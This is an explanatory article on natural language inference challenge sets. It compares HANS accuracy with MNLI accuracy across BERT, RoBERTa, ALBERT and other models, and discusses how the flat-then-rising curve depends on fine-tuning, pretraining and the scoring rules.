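# Flat-then-rising accuracy on HANS and other natural language inference challenge sets

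## Natural language inference, MNLI and the HANS test

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how two sentences relate in meaning. Given a premise and a hypothesis, a system chooses one of three labels: entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if it does neither. Researchers earlier called the task recognizing textual entailment. NLI is appealing as a benchmark because, as *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) argues, a system needs little except a good representation of what sentences mean to solve it, though that representation has to handle quantifiers, tense, belief, ambiguity and much else.

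*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives an example of each label. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". "okay well i live in Carrollton" is neutral towards "I have a house in Carrollton", since the speaker may rent a flat there. The labels reflect what an ordinary careful reader would infer, which is a looser standard than strict logic.

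### The MNLI corpus

All three pairs come from the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which supplies the training data for most of the experiments on this subject. To build it, Williams and colleagues took premises from ten sources of written and spoken American English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote three sentences: one definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. The three labels therefore occur about equally often. The 387 workers produced about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 form the training set.

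The other 40,000 pairs are split equally between a development set and a test set. Four more workers labelled each of these pairs afresh, and the majority label among the five became the official one. It matched the original writer's label 92.6% of the time. Training pairs have only the label their writer intended.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and two kinds of accuracy

The first models for MNLI started from ready-made word vectors and had to learn everything else about sentences from the labelled pairs. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) changed this by introducing a neural network from Google, also called BERT, that is trained in two steps. In pretraining, the network reads raw text with no task labels, consisting of 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The training procedure selects 15% of the word pieces, hides most of them, and adjusts the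 network to predict the originals from the words on either side. It also trains the network to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source. In fine-tuning, the researchers put a small classifier on top of the pretrained network, feed it premise and hypothesis as one sequence, and adjust all the parameters on labelled pairs.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pre-training. It makes three passes over the labelled data, which took at most an hour on Google's hardware of the time. This is also when the network is first trained on the NLI task. Whatever BERT learns about grammar comes mostly from the raw text, and fine-tuning on MNLI has to teach it which parts of that knowledge matter for inference.

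McCoy and colleagues distinguish in-distribution accuracy from out-of-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, which in practice means examples collected in the same way. Here it is usually measured on the MNLI development set, because the test labels are not public. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples produced in a different way.

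The line between data inside and outside the training distribution is not sharp. Half of the development set, the "mismatched" half, comes from five genres that the training set lacks, so it is strictly outside the training distribution. Yet Williams and colleagues found that their three baseline models did about equally well on matched and mismatched test data, and the best model scored 72.3% and 72.1% respectively. A new genre barely lowered these models' accuracy as long as crowdworkers had written the hypotheses in response to the same sort of prompt. A large drop requires a change in how the pairs are made.

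### Three nested shortcuts

A challenge set is a test set built so that a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers on a known part of it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced one called HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. To see the kind of shortcut it tests for, consider the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model may get this right because it can handle the passive, or because every word that matters in the hypothesis already appears in the premise. Changing the premise to "The actor was paid by the judge" separates these explanations, because the premise has the same words but no longer entails the hypothesis.

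HANS targets three shortcuts of this kind (the paper calls them heuristics).

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
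| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." → "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." → "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

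Each shortcut is a special case of the one before it, because an unbroken run of words from the premise uses only the premise's words, and a complete phrase is always an unbroken run. The second shortcut fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced" because the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but do not form a unit. "The lawyer" belongs with "near", and the senator is the one who danced. In the sentence with "if", "the actor slept" is a complete clause, but the third shortcut fails because "if" leaves open whether the actor slept.

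McCoy and colleagues had two reasons to think that models would learn these habits. First, MNLI contains only a few hundred counterexamples (pairs with high word overlap whose label is not entailment), since crowdworkers who need a false or undecided sentence seldom write one by rearranging the premise. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any NLI corpus collected this way would have the same gap. Second, some architectures encourage the shortcuts. A model that ignores word order can hardly avoid the lexical-overlap shortcut, and one that reads strictly from left to right might lean towards the subsequence version. The architectural reason applies less to BERT, which has access to word order.

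### Building HANS

McCoy and colleagues generated the HANS sentences from templates, which are sentence frames with slots. For each shortcut, they devised ten templates, five in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. One template for the subsequence shortcut has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling the slots gives "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each template yielded 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000 across the three shortcuts, half of them entailments.

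The three groups of examples do not overlap, so that the nesting does not blur the results. In the lexical-overlap group the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of the premise's words, and in the subsequence group it is never a complete phrase. Many templates also have a counterpart with the opposite label, so passives, relative clauses and conjunctions appear in both entailment and non-entailment examples. "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails that they resigned, while "Probably the artists saw the authors" leaves open whether they did. A model cannot do well on both labels by learning, for example, that a passive premise always means non-entailment.

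Two controls remove easier explanations for a model's answers:

- **Plausibility.** Had the templates produced "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd without comparing it to the premise. The core vocabulary therefore consists of nouns that can sensibly be the subject of every verb and the object of every transitive verb, hence all the doctors, lawyers and actors. Where a template needed other words, the authors chose them by hand.
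- **Verb frames.** "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only know this if it has seen "believe" followed by a whole clause. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in every construction the template requires.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the distinction between contradiction and neutral is often unclear for such sentences. A model's three possible answers therefore have to be reduced to two before scoring. A model that always followed the shortcuts would get every entailment right and everything else wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing.

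Some HANS templates confuse people. For example, "The senators paid in the office danced" is grammatical, but most readers have to reread it. On a sample of HANS, three linguists new to the dataset averaged 97%, while 95 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, even after excluding 105 others who had missed at least one simple control question. Other researchers had reported 92% for Mechanical Turk workers on MNLI pairs. More importantly, the workers in the HANS test scored 75% when the right answer was entailment and 77% when it was not, so they were not relying on word overlap, whereas a model with the same overall score could have a very different split.

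### The straight line on image test sets

Image classifiers that do better on one test set also tend to do better on a newly collected one, so one might expect models that do better on MNLI to do better on HANS too. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Every model lost accuracy, between 3 and 15 points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was close to 1.69 times the old one, minus 72.7. For a network with 93.5% on the old test set, this formula predicts 85.3%, and the measured value was 85.2%. Each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.7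 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this to more than 3,000 trained models and to other kinds of shift, including satellite photographs from later years and wildlife cameras in new places. They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on one axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the other, and fitted

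$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. On one reproduction of CIFAR-10 the line accounted for 99.5% of the variance among 1,060 models. Changing the size of a network, the length of its training or the amount of training data moved it along the line and not off it. Where this holds, in-distribution accuracy is all one needs to predict the other number.

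The linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not hold everywhere. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% in-distribution accuracy whose out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95%. They also analyse a simple model in which two classes form round Gaussian clouds, and the shift rescales the clouds and nudges their centres in a random direction. They prove that a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction stays close to the line, and closer as the number of dimensions grows. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the relation can become highly non-linear. If pretraining data carry information about the shift, pretrained models can have higher out-of-distribution accuracy than the line predicts.

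Both conditions describe HANS fairly well. McCoy and colleagues chose the sentences because they expected models trained on MNLI to fail on them, and BERT has already seen subjects, objects and clauses in billions of words of pretraining text. A simpler reason to doubt the straight line is that MNLI contains so few counterexamples that a model can improve a great deal on MNLI without getting any better at those examples. A straight line would therefore be surprising, though none of this predicts what shape the relation takes instead, since the theory concerns linear classifiers on artificial data.

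Other work on language supports this. *GLUE-X* (2022) reports a linear relation across language tasks overall, but an extremely weak one for two paraphrase detection tasks. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions linear, piecewise linear and V-shaped relations on a suite of out-of-distribution language tests. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. A positive relation is still the usual one, and *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats it as so common in language models that the analysis subtracts it before comparing out-of-distribution tests with each other.

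As models fine-tuned on MNLI improve by some twenty points on MNLI, their HANS accuracy stays near 50% (the flat segment). Beyond a certain threshold, stronger pretrained models gain 25 points or more on HANS for a few further points on MNLI (the rising segment). Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) noticed this threshold in *Generalization in NLI* when they compared BERT models of increasing size.

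## HANS accuracy plotted against MNLI accuracy

McCoy and colleagues released HANS with results for four models. Three were trained only on MNLI. DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and ignores their order. ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) processes the words in sequence. SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) receives a grammatical parse with each sentence and combines the words phrase by phrase. The fourth model, BERT-base (the smaller of the two original BERT models), was pretrained before being trained on MNLI.

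| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment pairs | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50.3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50.2 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 50.7 |
| BERT-base | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 54.7 |

All figures are percentages, and the last column is the mean of the six HANS groups. The models predicted "entailment" for nearly every example, so nine of the twelve non-entailment accuracies are below 10%. Overall HANS accuracy varies by less than five points, although MNLI accuracy varies by 17.

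Among these four models, higher MNLI accuracy does not always come with higher HANS accuracy. SPINN is the weakest on MNLI but gets more of the HANS non-entailment pairs right than DA or ESIM. McCoy and colleagues suggest that SPINN benefits from its parsed input, in which the misleading run of words in a subsequence pair never forms a unit.

BERT-base averaged 12% on the non-entailment pairs, and most of that came from a few templates. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists", and on about half of the pairs where the hypothesis repeats a clause introduced by "if" or "unless". It scored 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and object. McCoy and colleagues could not say whether BERT's small lead over the other three models came from its architecture or its pretraining text, since those models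 had neither.

### The flat and rising segments

Those results came from only one pretrained model, so they could not show what happens above 84% on MNLI. Bhargava and colleagues filled in the range by fine-tuning models of many sizes, all with HuggingFace's standard trainer. Their set includes four miniature BERTs and two sizes of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but about ten times as much pretraining text. Each score is an average of three runs.

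| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 72.3 | 51.0 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 76.5 | 50.4 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-base, MNLI accuracy rises by 19.3 points and HANS accuracy by 4.0, or about 0.2 HANS points per MNLI point. From BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, MNLI accuracy rises by 6.6 points and HANS accuracy by 26.0, or about 4 HANS points per MNLI point, a slope about 19 times as steep.

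The rising segment is very uneven, though. The step from BERT-base to BERT-large accounts for 18 of its 26 points on HANS. The next step, to RoBERTa-base, adds 1.6 points on MNLI and only 1.1 on HANS. From BERT-large to RoBERTa-large the slope is 1.8, about what Recht and colleagues found between the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets. One could therefore describe the data as a single jump followed by a fairly ordinary climb. Four models are too few to decide between the two descriptions.

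Tu, Lalwani and colleagues had reported a similar pattern a year earlier in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs (passes over the training data), kept the version with the best accuracy on the development set, and averaged over five random seeds. They took the ESIM scores from earlier work.

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
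|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

The model in the top row has the architecture of BERT-base but starts from random weights, which helps answer the question McCoy and colleagues left open. Trained on MNLI alone, this architecture does no better than chance on HANS. Pretraining adds 16.6 points on MNLI and 12.6 on HANS. Between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, HANS accuracy rises 3.2 points for each point of MNLI accuracy. This is somewhat less than in the data of Bhargava and colleagues because BERT-base starts higher here.

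Plain baseline models in other papers of the period, which tested methods of removing shortcuts, fall in the same regions of the plot. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) reports 78.7% on MNLI and 50.6% on HANS for a model without BERT's pretraining, and 84.2% and 62.4% for BERT. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), a very small BERT reached 68% on MNLI and got at most 1.3% of the subsequence and constituent non-entailment pairs right. In all of these studies, no model with ordinary MNLI training that scored 80% or less on MNLI exceeded 53% on HANS.

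### The bend on the probit scale

Plotting accuracy as a percentage can itself bend the curve. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line between two accuracies can hold only over a limited range. For this reason, Miller and colleagues plotted both axes on the probit scale, the Φ⁻¹ in their formula, and found that the linear trends became much more precise. The scale converts 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2.

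Applied to the ends of the two segments in the data of Bhargava and colleagues, the transformation gives:

| Model | MNLI, probit | HANS, probit |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| BERT-base | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1.30 | 0.84 |

The two slopes are

$$\frac{0.10 - 0.00}{0.98 - 0.37} \approx 0.16 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.84 - 0.10}{1.30 - 0.98} \approx 2.35$$

On the probit scale, the second slope is still about 14 times the first (computed from unrounded values). The scale stretches the MNLI axis about twice as much at 90% as at 64%, which flattens the rising segment a little, but it also somewhat stretches the HANS axis between 50% and 80%. A straight probit line through BERT-tiny and BERT-base predicts 56% on HANS for RoBERTa-large, while Bhargava and colleagues measured 80%.

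This check matters because two straight pieces fit many curves well. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) compared fits for the old and new ImageNet test sets. A single line through the raw accuracies had an R² of 0.988, and a two-piece line had 0.997, practically the same as a single line on the probit scale. A good two-piece fit is weak evidence for a threshold, since the relation may be a gentle curve that the probit scale straightens. The probit scale does not straighten the bend on HANS, but eight points are too few to show whether that bend is a sharp corner or a tight curve.

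A relation that stays curved has a precedent in image classification. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets with a large and a small subgroup, then tested them on equal shares of both. In some datasets the label was correlated with an irrelevant feature, for example when most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. The relation between accuracy on the large and the small subgroup stayed non-linear on the probit scale in these datasets, but became linear in datasets with rare subgroups and no such correlation. Liang and colleagues also varied the strength of the correlation while keeping the number of training images, class balance and subgroup sizes fixed, and found that the relation curved more as the correlation got stronger.

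Word overlap plays the same role in MNLI as the indoor background does in the cats and dogs dataset. The experiment makes it plausible that a shortcut in the training data can bend the curve, but it doesn't show how sharp the bend should be for MNLI, because counterexamples are much rarer there than the small subgroups are in most of these image datasets. Those subgroups typically made up a tenth of the training data.

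Liang and colleagues also point out that accuracy on the two datasets need not follow such a curve. Suppose a system picks a model at random for each question, RoBERTa-large three times out of four and BERT-tiny otherwise. Using the scores from Bhargava and colleagues, this system would match BERT-base on MNLI, at about 84%, but reach about 72% on HANS, where BERT-base has 54%. The flat segment therefore reflects what these models learn rather than a limit set by their MNLI accuracy.

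### Different HANS scores at the same MNLI accuracy

Bhargava and colleagues also tested ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses the same parameters in several layers. It does not fit the single curve of HANS accuracy against MNLI accuracy that the tables so far suggest. With the HuggingFace trainer, ALBERT-base scored 83.1% on MNLI and 66.6% on HANS. BERT-base scored slightly higher on MNLI, at 83.7%, but almost 13 points lower on HANS. HANS accuracy does not start rising at a fixed number of parameters either, since ALBERT-base has only 11 million, fewer than BERT-small, which is on the flat part of the curve.

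The difference between ALBERT and BERT on HANS disappears with a change of software, which suggests that ALBERT's design did not cause it. Bhargava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with their own trainer, built on the PyTorch Lightning library, using the same optimizer and similar learning rates. BERT-base now averaged 69% on HANS over 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 84.0% on MNLI. ALBERT-base had 69.2% on HANS and 84.2% on MNLI. The change raised BERT-base's accuracy by 15 points on HANS but only 0.3 points on MNLI.

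The Lightning trainer barely improved the HANS accuracy of the miniature BERTs, which stayed between 50% and 52.3%. The curve therefore still bends, but at a lower MNLI accuracy. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rises by 12.6 points and HANS accuracy by 2. From BERT-medium to RoBERTa-large, MNLI accuracy rises by 10 points and HANS accuracy by 30. BERT-base is well up the rising segment with the Lightning trainer but at the end of the flat segment with the other trainer.

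Bhargava and colleagues did not isolate the setting responsible. Fine-tuning length is a good candidate, because they found that better HANS scores require longer fine-tuning, and their 69% comes after four epochs. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base levelled off on MNLI after about three epochs, while its HANS accuracy kept climbing until around the tenth. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also notes that fine-tuning BERT-base for more than ten epochs significantly improves its HANS results. On a plot of HANS against MNLI, longer fine-tuning can move a model almost straight up, whereas longer training moved Miller and colleagues' image classifiers along the line.

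Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, report an extreme case on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. BERT-large after six epochs and RoBERTa-base after one scored 85.8% and 85.9% on MNLI, but 68.0% and 9.7% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails. These are medians of six runs, so one unlucky seed cannot explain the gap.

The fine-tuning method can also keep HANS accuracy low. Bhargava and colleagues tried adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a network whose pretrained weights stay fixed. RoBERTa-base with adapters scored 86.3% on MNLI but only 57.2% on HANS, while BERT-large with ordinary fine-tuning scored 72.0% on HANS with slightly lower MNLI accuracy. The adapter results come from single runs, so they deserve less weight than the others.

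The spread is easiest to see for BERT-base alone, because many teams fine-tuned it. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports another baseline, averaged over four runs.

| BERT-base as fine-tuned by | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues, adapters | 82.6 | 51.0 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, HuggingFace trainer | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| McCoy and colleagues | 84 | 54.7 |
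| *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* | 84.5 | 61.9 |
| *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| Tu and colleagues | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, Lightning trainer | 84.0 | 69 |

All seven rows report the same type of model, and their MNLI scores are within two points of each other, but their HANS scores range over 18 points. That range is as large as the gain from BERT-base to BERT-large with the HuggingFace trainer. Anyone who combines scores from different papers into one plot may therefore mistake a difference in fine-tuning for a difference between models.

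### Correlation and cause

The scatter supports some rough predictions. A model that has ordinary fine-tuning and scores 80% or less on MNLI will probably score close to chance on HANS. The RoBERTa models of Bhargava and colleagues and of Tu and colleagues, all above 87% on MNLI, score between 73% and 82% on HANS. Between 80% and 87% on MNLI, where a prediction is most wanted, MNLI accuracy does little to predict HANS accuracy.

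Higher MNLI accuracy may not itself cause higher HANS accuracy. The Lightning trainer raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy by 15 points with almost no change on MNLI, so a gain on MNLI is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, since the miniature BERTs gain 15 points on MNLI but only about one on HANS. More likely, pretraining improves both scores, by different amounts and at different stages.

The models in the scatter also differ in too many ways to single out a cause. BERT-large has more parameters than BERT-base, RoBERTa was pretrained on more text, and ALBERT shares parameters across layers. Each model also comes from a particular pretraining run. Bhargava and colleagues admit that RoBERTa-base may generalize more consistently than BERT-large only because its pretraining run happened to turn out better. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds can't rule this out, because every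 repetition starts from the same pretrained weights.

Size alone is not enough for high accuracy on HANS. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, language models with up to 32 billion parameters scored between 50% and 57% on HANS after tuning on just 32 labelled pairs from SNLI, an older NLI corpus.

Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative. Tu and colleagues compared BERT-base with and without pretraining. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) varied only the amount of training data. They used distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The students were small versions of DeBERTa-v3, an encoder like BERT, and of Qwen2.5, a language model that generates text. They were trained on MNLI pairs and paraphrases of them, with more weight on pairs for which the teacher's answers were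 more stable across paraphrases.

| MNLI pairs used | DeBERTa-v3: MNLI | DeBERTa-v3: HANS | Qwen2.5: MNLI | Qwen2.5: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.3 | 52.0 | 81.9 | 53.2 |
| 8,000 | 84.3 | 52.4 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| 10,000 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 83.5 | 59.1 |
| 30,000 | 86.4 | 62.6 | 85.0 | 60.3 |
| 50,000 | 87.4 | 68.2 | 85.6 | 66.2 |

Going from 8,000 to 10,000 pairs added 0.5 points on MNLI and 8.4 points on HANS for the DeBERTa student, and 0.8 and 5.0 points for the Qwen student. HANS accuracy can therefore rise steeply without any change in architecture, size or pretraining. The flat part here spans only about one MNLI point, so it is weaker evidence of a bend than the miniature BERTs provide. Kannangara and Dutta don't report the spread between runs for these scores, but in their main experiments the standard deviation on HANS was at most 1.7 points, well below either student's gain.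 A larger sample of MNLI has more counterexamples but also more of every other kind of example, so this comparison doesn't show what the students learned from the extra pairs.

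## How HANS scoring shapes the curve

A model fine-tuned on MNLI gives each pair probabilities for three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), but HANS has only two, entailment and non-entailment. Neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart for a pair like "The actor was helped by the judge" and "The actor helped the judge", because the actor may also have helped the judge, but the premise suggests that he didn't. McCoy and colleagues therefore take the model's most probable label and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

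Later work mostly keeps this rule. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use it unchanged in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) uses the larger of the neutral and contradiction values as the score for non-entailment, which always gives the same answer as the original rule.

The last step is an average. HANS has 15,000 pairs with each label, so the share of correct answers is

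$$\text{overall accuracy} = \frac{\text{entailment accuracy} + \text{non-entailment accuracy}}{2}$$

Three strategies that ignore the sentences altogether all score 50%:

| Strategy | Entailment accuracy | Non-entailment accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer entailment | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always answer neutral or contradiction | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Guess evenly among the three labels | 33.3 | 66.7 | 50 |

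The same holds for any model that answers "entailment" equally often on both halves. If it gives that answer for a share *q* of each half, its two accuracies are *q* and 1 − *q*, and their mean is one half. Bhargava and colleagues average the accuracies for the two labels because, they point out, a random three-label model leans towards non-entailment. This does not change the score on HANS, because the halves are equal in size. On a test set with three times as many non-entailments as entailments, always answering "non-entailment" would score 75% on plain accuracy but still 50% on the average.

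A score of 50% on HANS means the model is equally likely to answer "entailment" whether that answer is right or wrong. The score doesn't show how often the model gives that answer.

### Opposite answers with the same score

Most models on the flat segment answer "entailment" almost every time. For example, the very small BERT in *Learning from others' mistakes* gets between 99.4% and 100% of the entailment pairs right in each of the three groups. But *When Does Meaning Backfire?* shows that a model can also reach 50% by mostly answering "non-entailment". In its experiments, BERT-base received Abstract Meaning Representations (AMRs), which are graphs of who did what to whom, instead of the sentences or along with them.

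| Input to BERT-base | MNLI | HANS pairs labelled entailment | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 84 | 94.7 | 52 |
| AMR only | 74 | 98.3 | 51 |
| Text with AMR written out | 83 | 13.4 | 47 |

According to an appendix to the paper, the AMR-only model predicts "non-entailment" on about 98% of the pairs, but the main text and the table of predictions both give "entailment".

The last two columns are enough to calculate accuracy on entailments and non-entailments separately. The text model gets about 97% of the entailments and 7% of the non-entailments right, and the model with both inputs gets about 10% and 84%. On a plot of overall HANS accuracy against MNLI accuracy, these two models would be close together on the flat segment, although they give opposite answers to most of the pairs.

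A change in the training objective can have the same effect. The usual objective penalizes a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) tried focal loss, which multiplies this penalty by (1 − *p*)^γ, in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*. A larger γ gives less weight to pairs that the model already gets right with confidence, and they hoped the rare counterexamples would then count for more. They trained BERT-base and InferSent, an older recurrent network with pretrained word vectors, five times with each setting. The accuracies below for the two halves are means over the three HANS groups.

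| Model | γ | MNLI | Entailment accuracy | Non-entailment accuracy | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0 | 69.5 | 98.7 | 2.6 | 50.7 |
| InferSent | 5 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 29.4 | 53.2 |
| InferSent | 10 | 64.5 | 1.0 | 98.6 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 0 | 83.8 | 99.6 | 4.8 | 52.2 |
| BERT-base | 5 | 82.7 | 92.0 | 27.1 | 59.5 |
| BERT-base | 10 | 81.8 | 19.8 | 92.7 | 56.2 |

InferSent goes from almost always answering "entailment" to almost never doing so, while its overall accuracy stays within about three points. BERT-base with γ = 10 scores four points higher than with ordinary training, but it gets only a fifth of the entailments right.

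Overall accuracy can also hide a broken evaluation. In a bug report reproduced as Lightrun's *huggingface transformers issue with hans evaluation*, a user ran HuggingFace's example HANS script on BERT and ALBERT models trained on MNLI and got 0% for every entailment group and 100% for every non-entailment group. The user suspected an error because the entailment scores should have been higher than the non-entailment scores. The average was exactly 50%, which would have looked like an ordinary result for BERT.

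### Taking the top label or adding two labels

One could add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction and compare the sum with the probability of entailment, instead of taking the most probable label. Suppose a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25. Taking the most probable label gives entailment, but neutral and contradiction add up to 0.60, so comparing the sum gives non-entailment.

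The two rules can disagree only when entailment is the top label but has a probability below one half. When they do, adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities changes the answer from "entailment" to "non-entailment", so it can only raise accuracy on non-entailment examples and lower it on entailment examples.

McCoy and colleagues tried both rules and found little difference, since their four models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability. When the researchers merged the labels before training, the models still answered "entailment" for almost every pair, even though two thirds of the training pairs were then labelled "non-entailment". BERT-base got an average of 9% of the non-entailment pairs right, compared with 12% under the usual procedure. The merge therefore doesn't explain why these models stay at 50%.

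However, all four of those models are on the flat segment, where most answers are far from the point where the choice of rule could change them. The choice matters more for models with less certain outputs, such as those trained with focal loss, which Rajič and colleagues found to produce less extreme probabilities. It could also matter on the rising segment, if the answers for many pairs there are close to changing.

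A pair's margin is the logarithm of the ratio of its larger non-entailment probability (neutral or contradiction) to its entailment probability. Under the top-label rule, the model answers "non-entailment" when the margin is above zero. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities raises the margin by at most log 2, about 0.69, when the two are equal. If the margins average zero with a standard deviation of 4, adding the probabilities raises non-entailment accuracy from 50% to at most 57%. With a standard deviation of 1, accuracy could reach 76%.

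### A steady change that looks like a threshold

Accuracy counts only whether a margin is above or below zero, and this can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that the margins on the non-entailment half follow a normal distribution with unit variance, and that their mean μ climbs steadily from −3 to 1 as models improve. Non-entailment accuracy is then Φ(μ), the share of the distribution above zero. If entailment accuracy stays perfect, the scores are:

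| Mean margin | Non-entailment accuracy | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1 | 50 |
| −2 | 2.3 | 51 |
| −1 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 75 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 92 |

The mean margin increases by the same amount from each row to the next, but the first step adds one point to overall accuracy and each of the last two adds 17. The curve is about 90 times as steep at a mean margin of 0 as at −3. Accuracy can therefore stay flat and then rise without any sudden change in the model. The same argument appears in the dispute over whether emergent abilities of large language models are a product of the metric.

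One can roughly check whether this explains the curve of Bhargava and colleagues. They report only overall accuracy, but if entailment accuracy is close to 100%, non-entailment accuracy is about twice the overall accuracy minus 100. The probit of that number is the mean margin the example would require. The table uses their scores with the HuggingFace trainer and leaves out BERT-tiny, since a non-entailment accuracy of 0% has no finite probit.

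| Model | MNLI, probit | HANS overall, probit | Implied non-entailment accuracy | Implied mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 0.59 | 0.02 | 1.9 | −2.07 |
| BERT-medium | 0.83 | 0.03 | 2.0 | −2.05 |
| BERT-base | 0.98 | 0.10 | 8.0 | −1.41 |
| BERT-large | 1.08 | 0.58 | 44.1 | −0.15 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1.30 | 0.84 | 59.9 | 0.25 |

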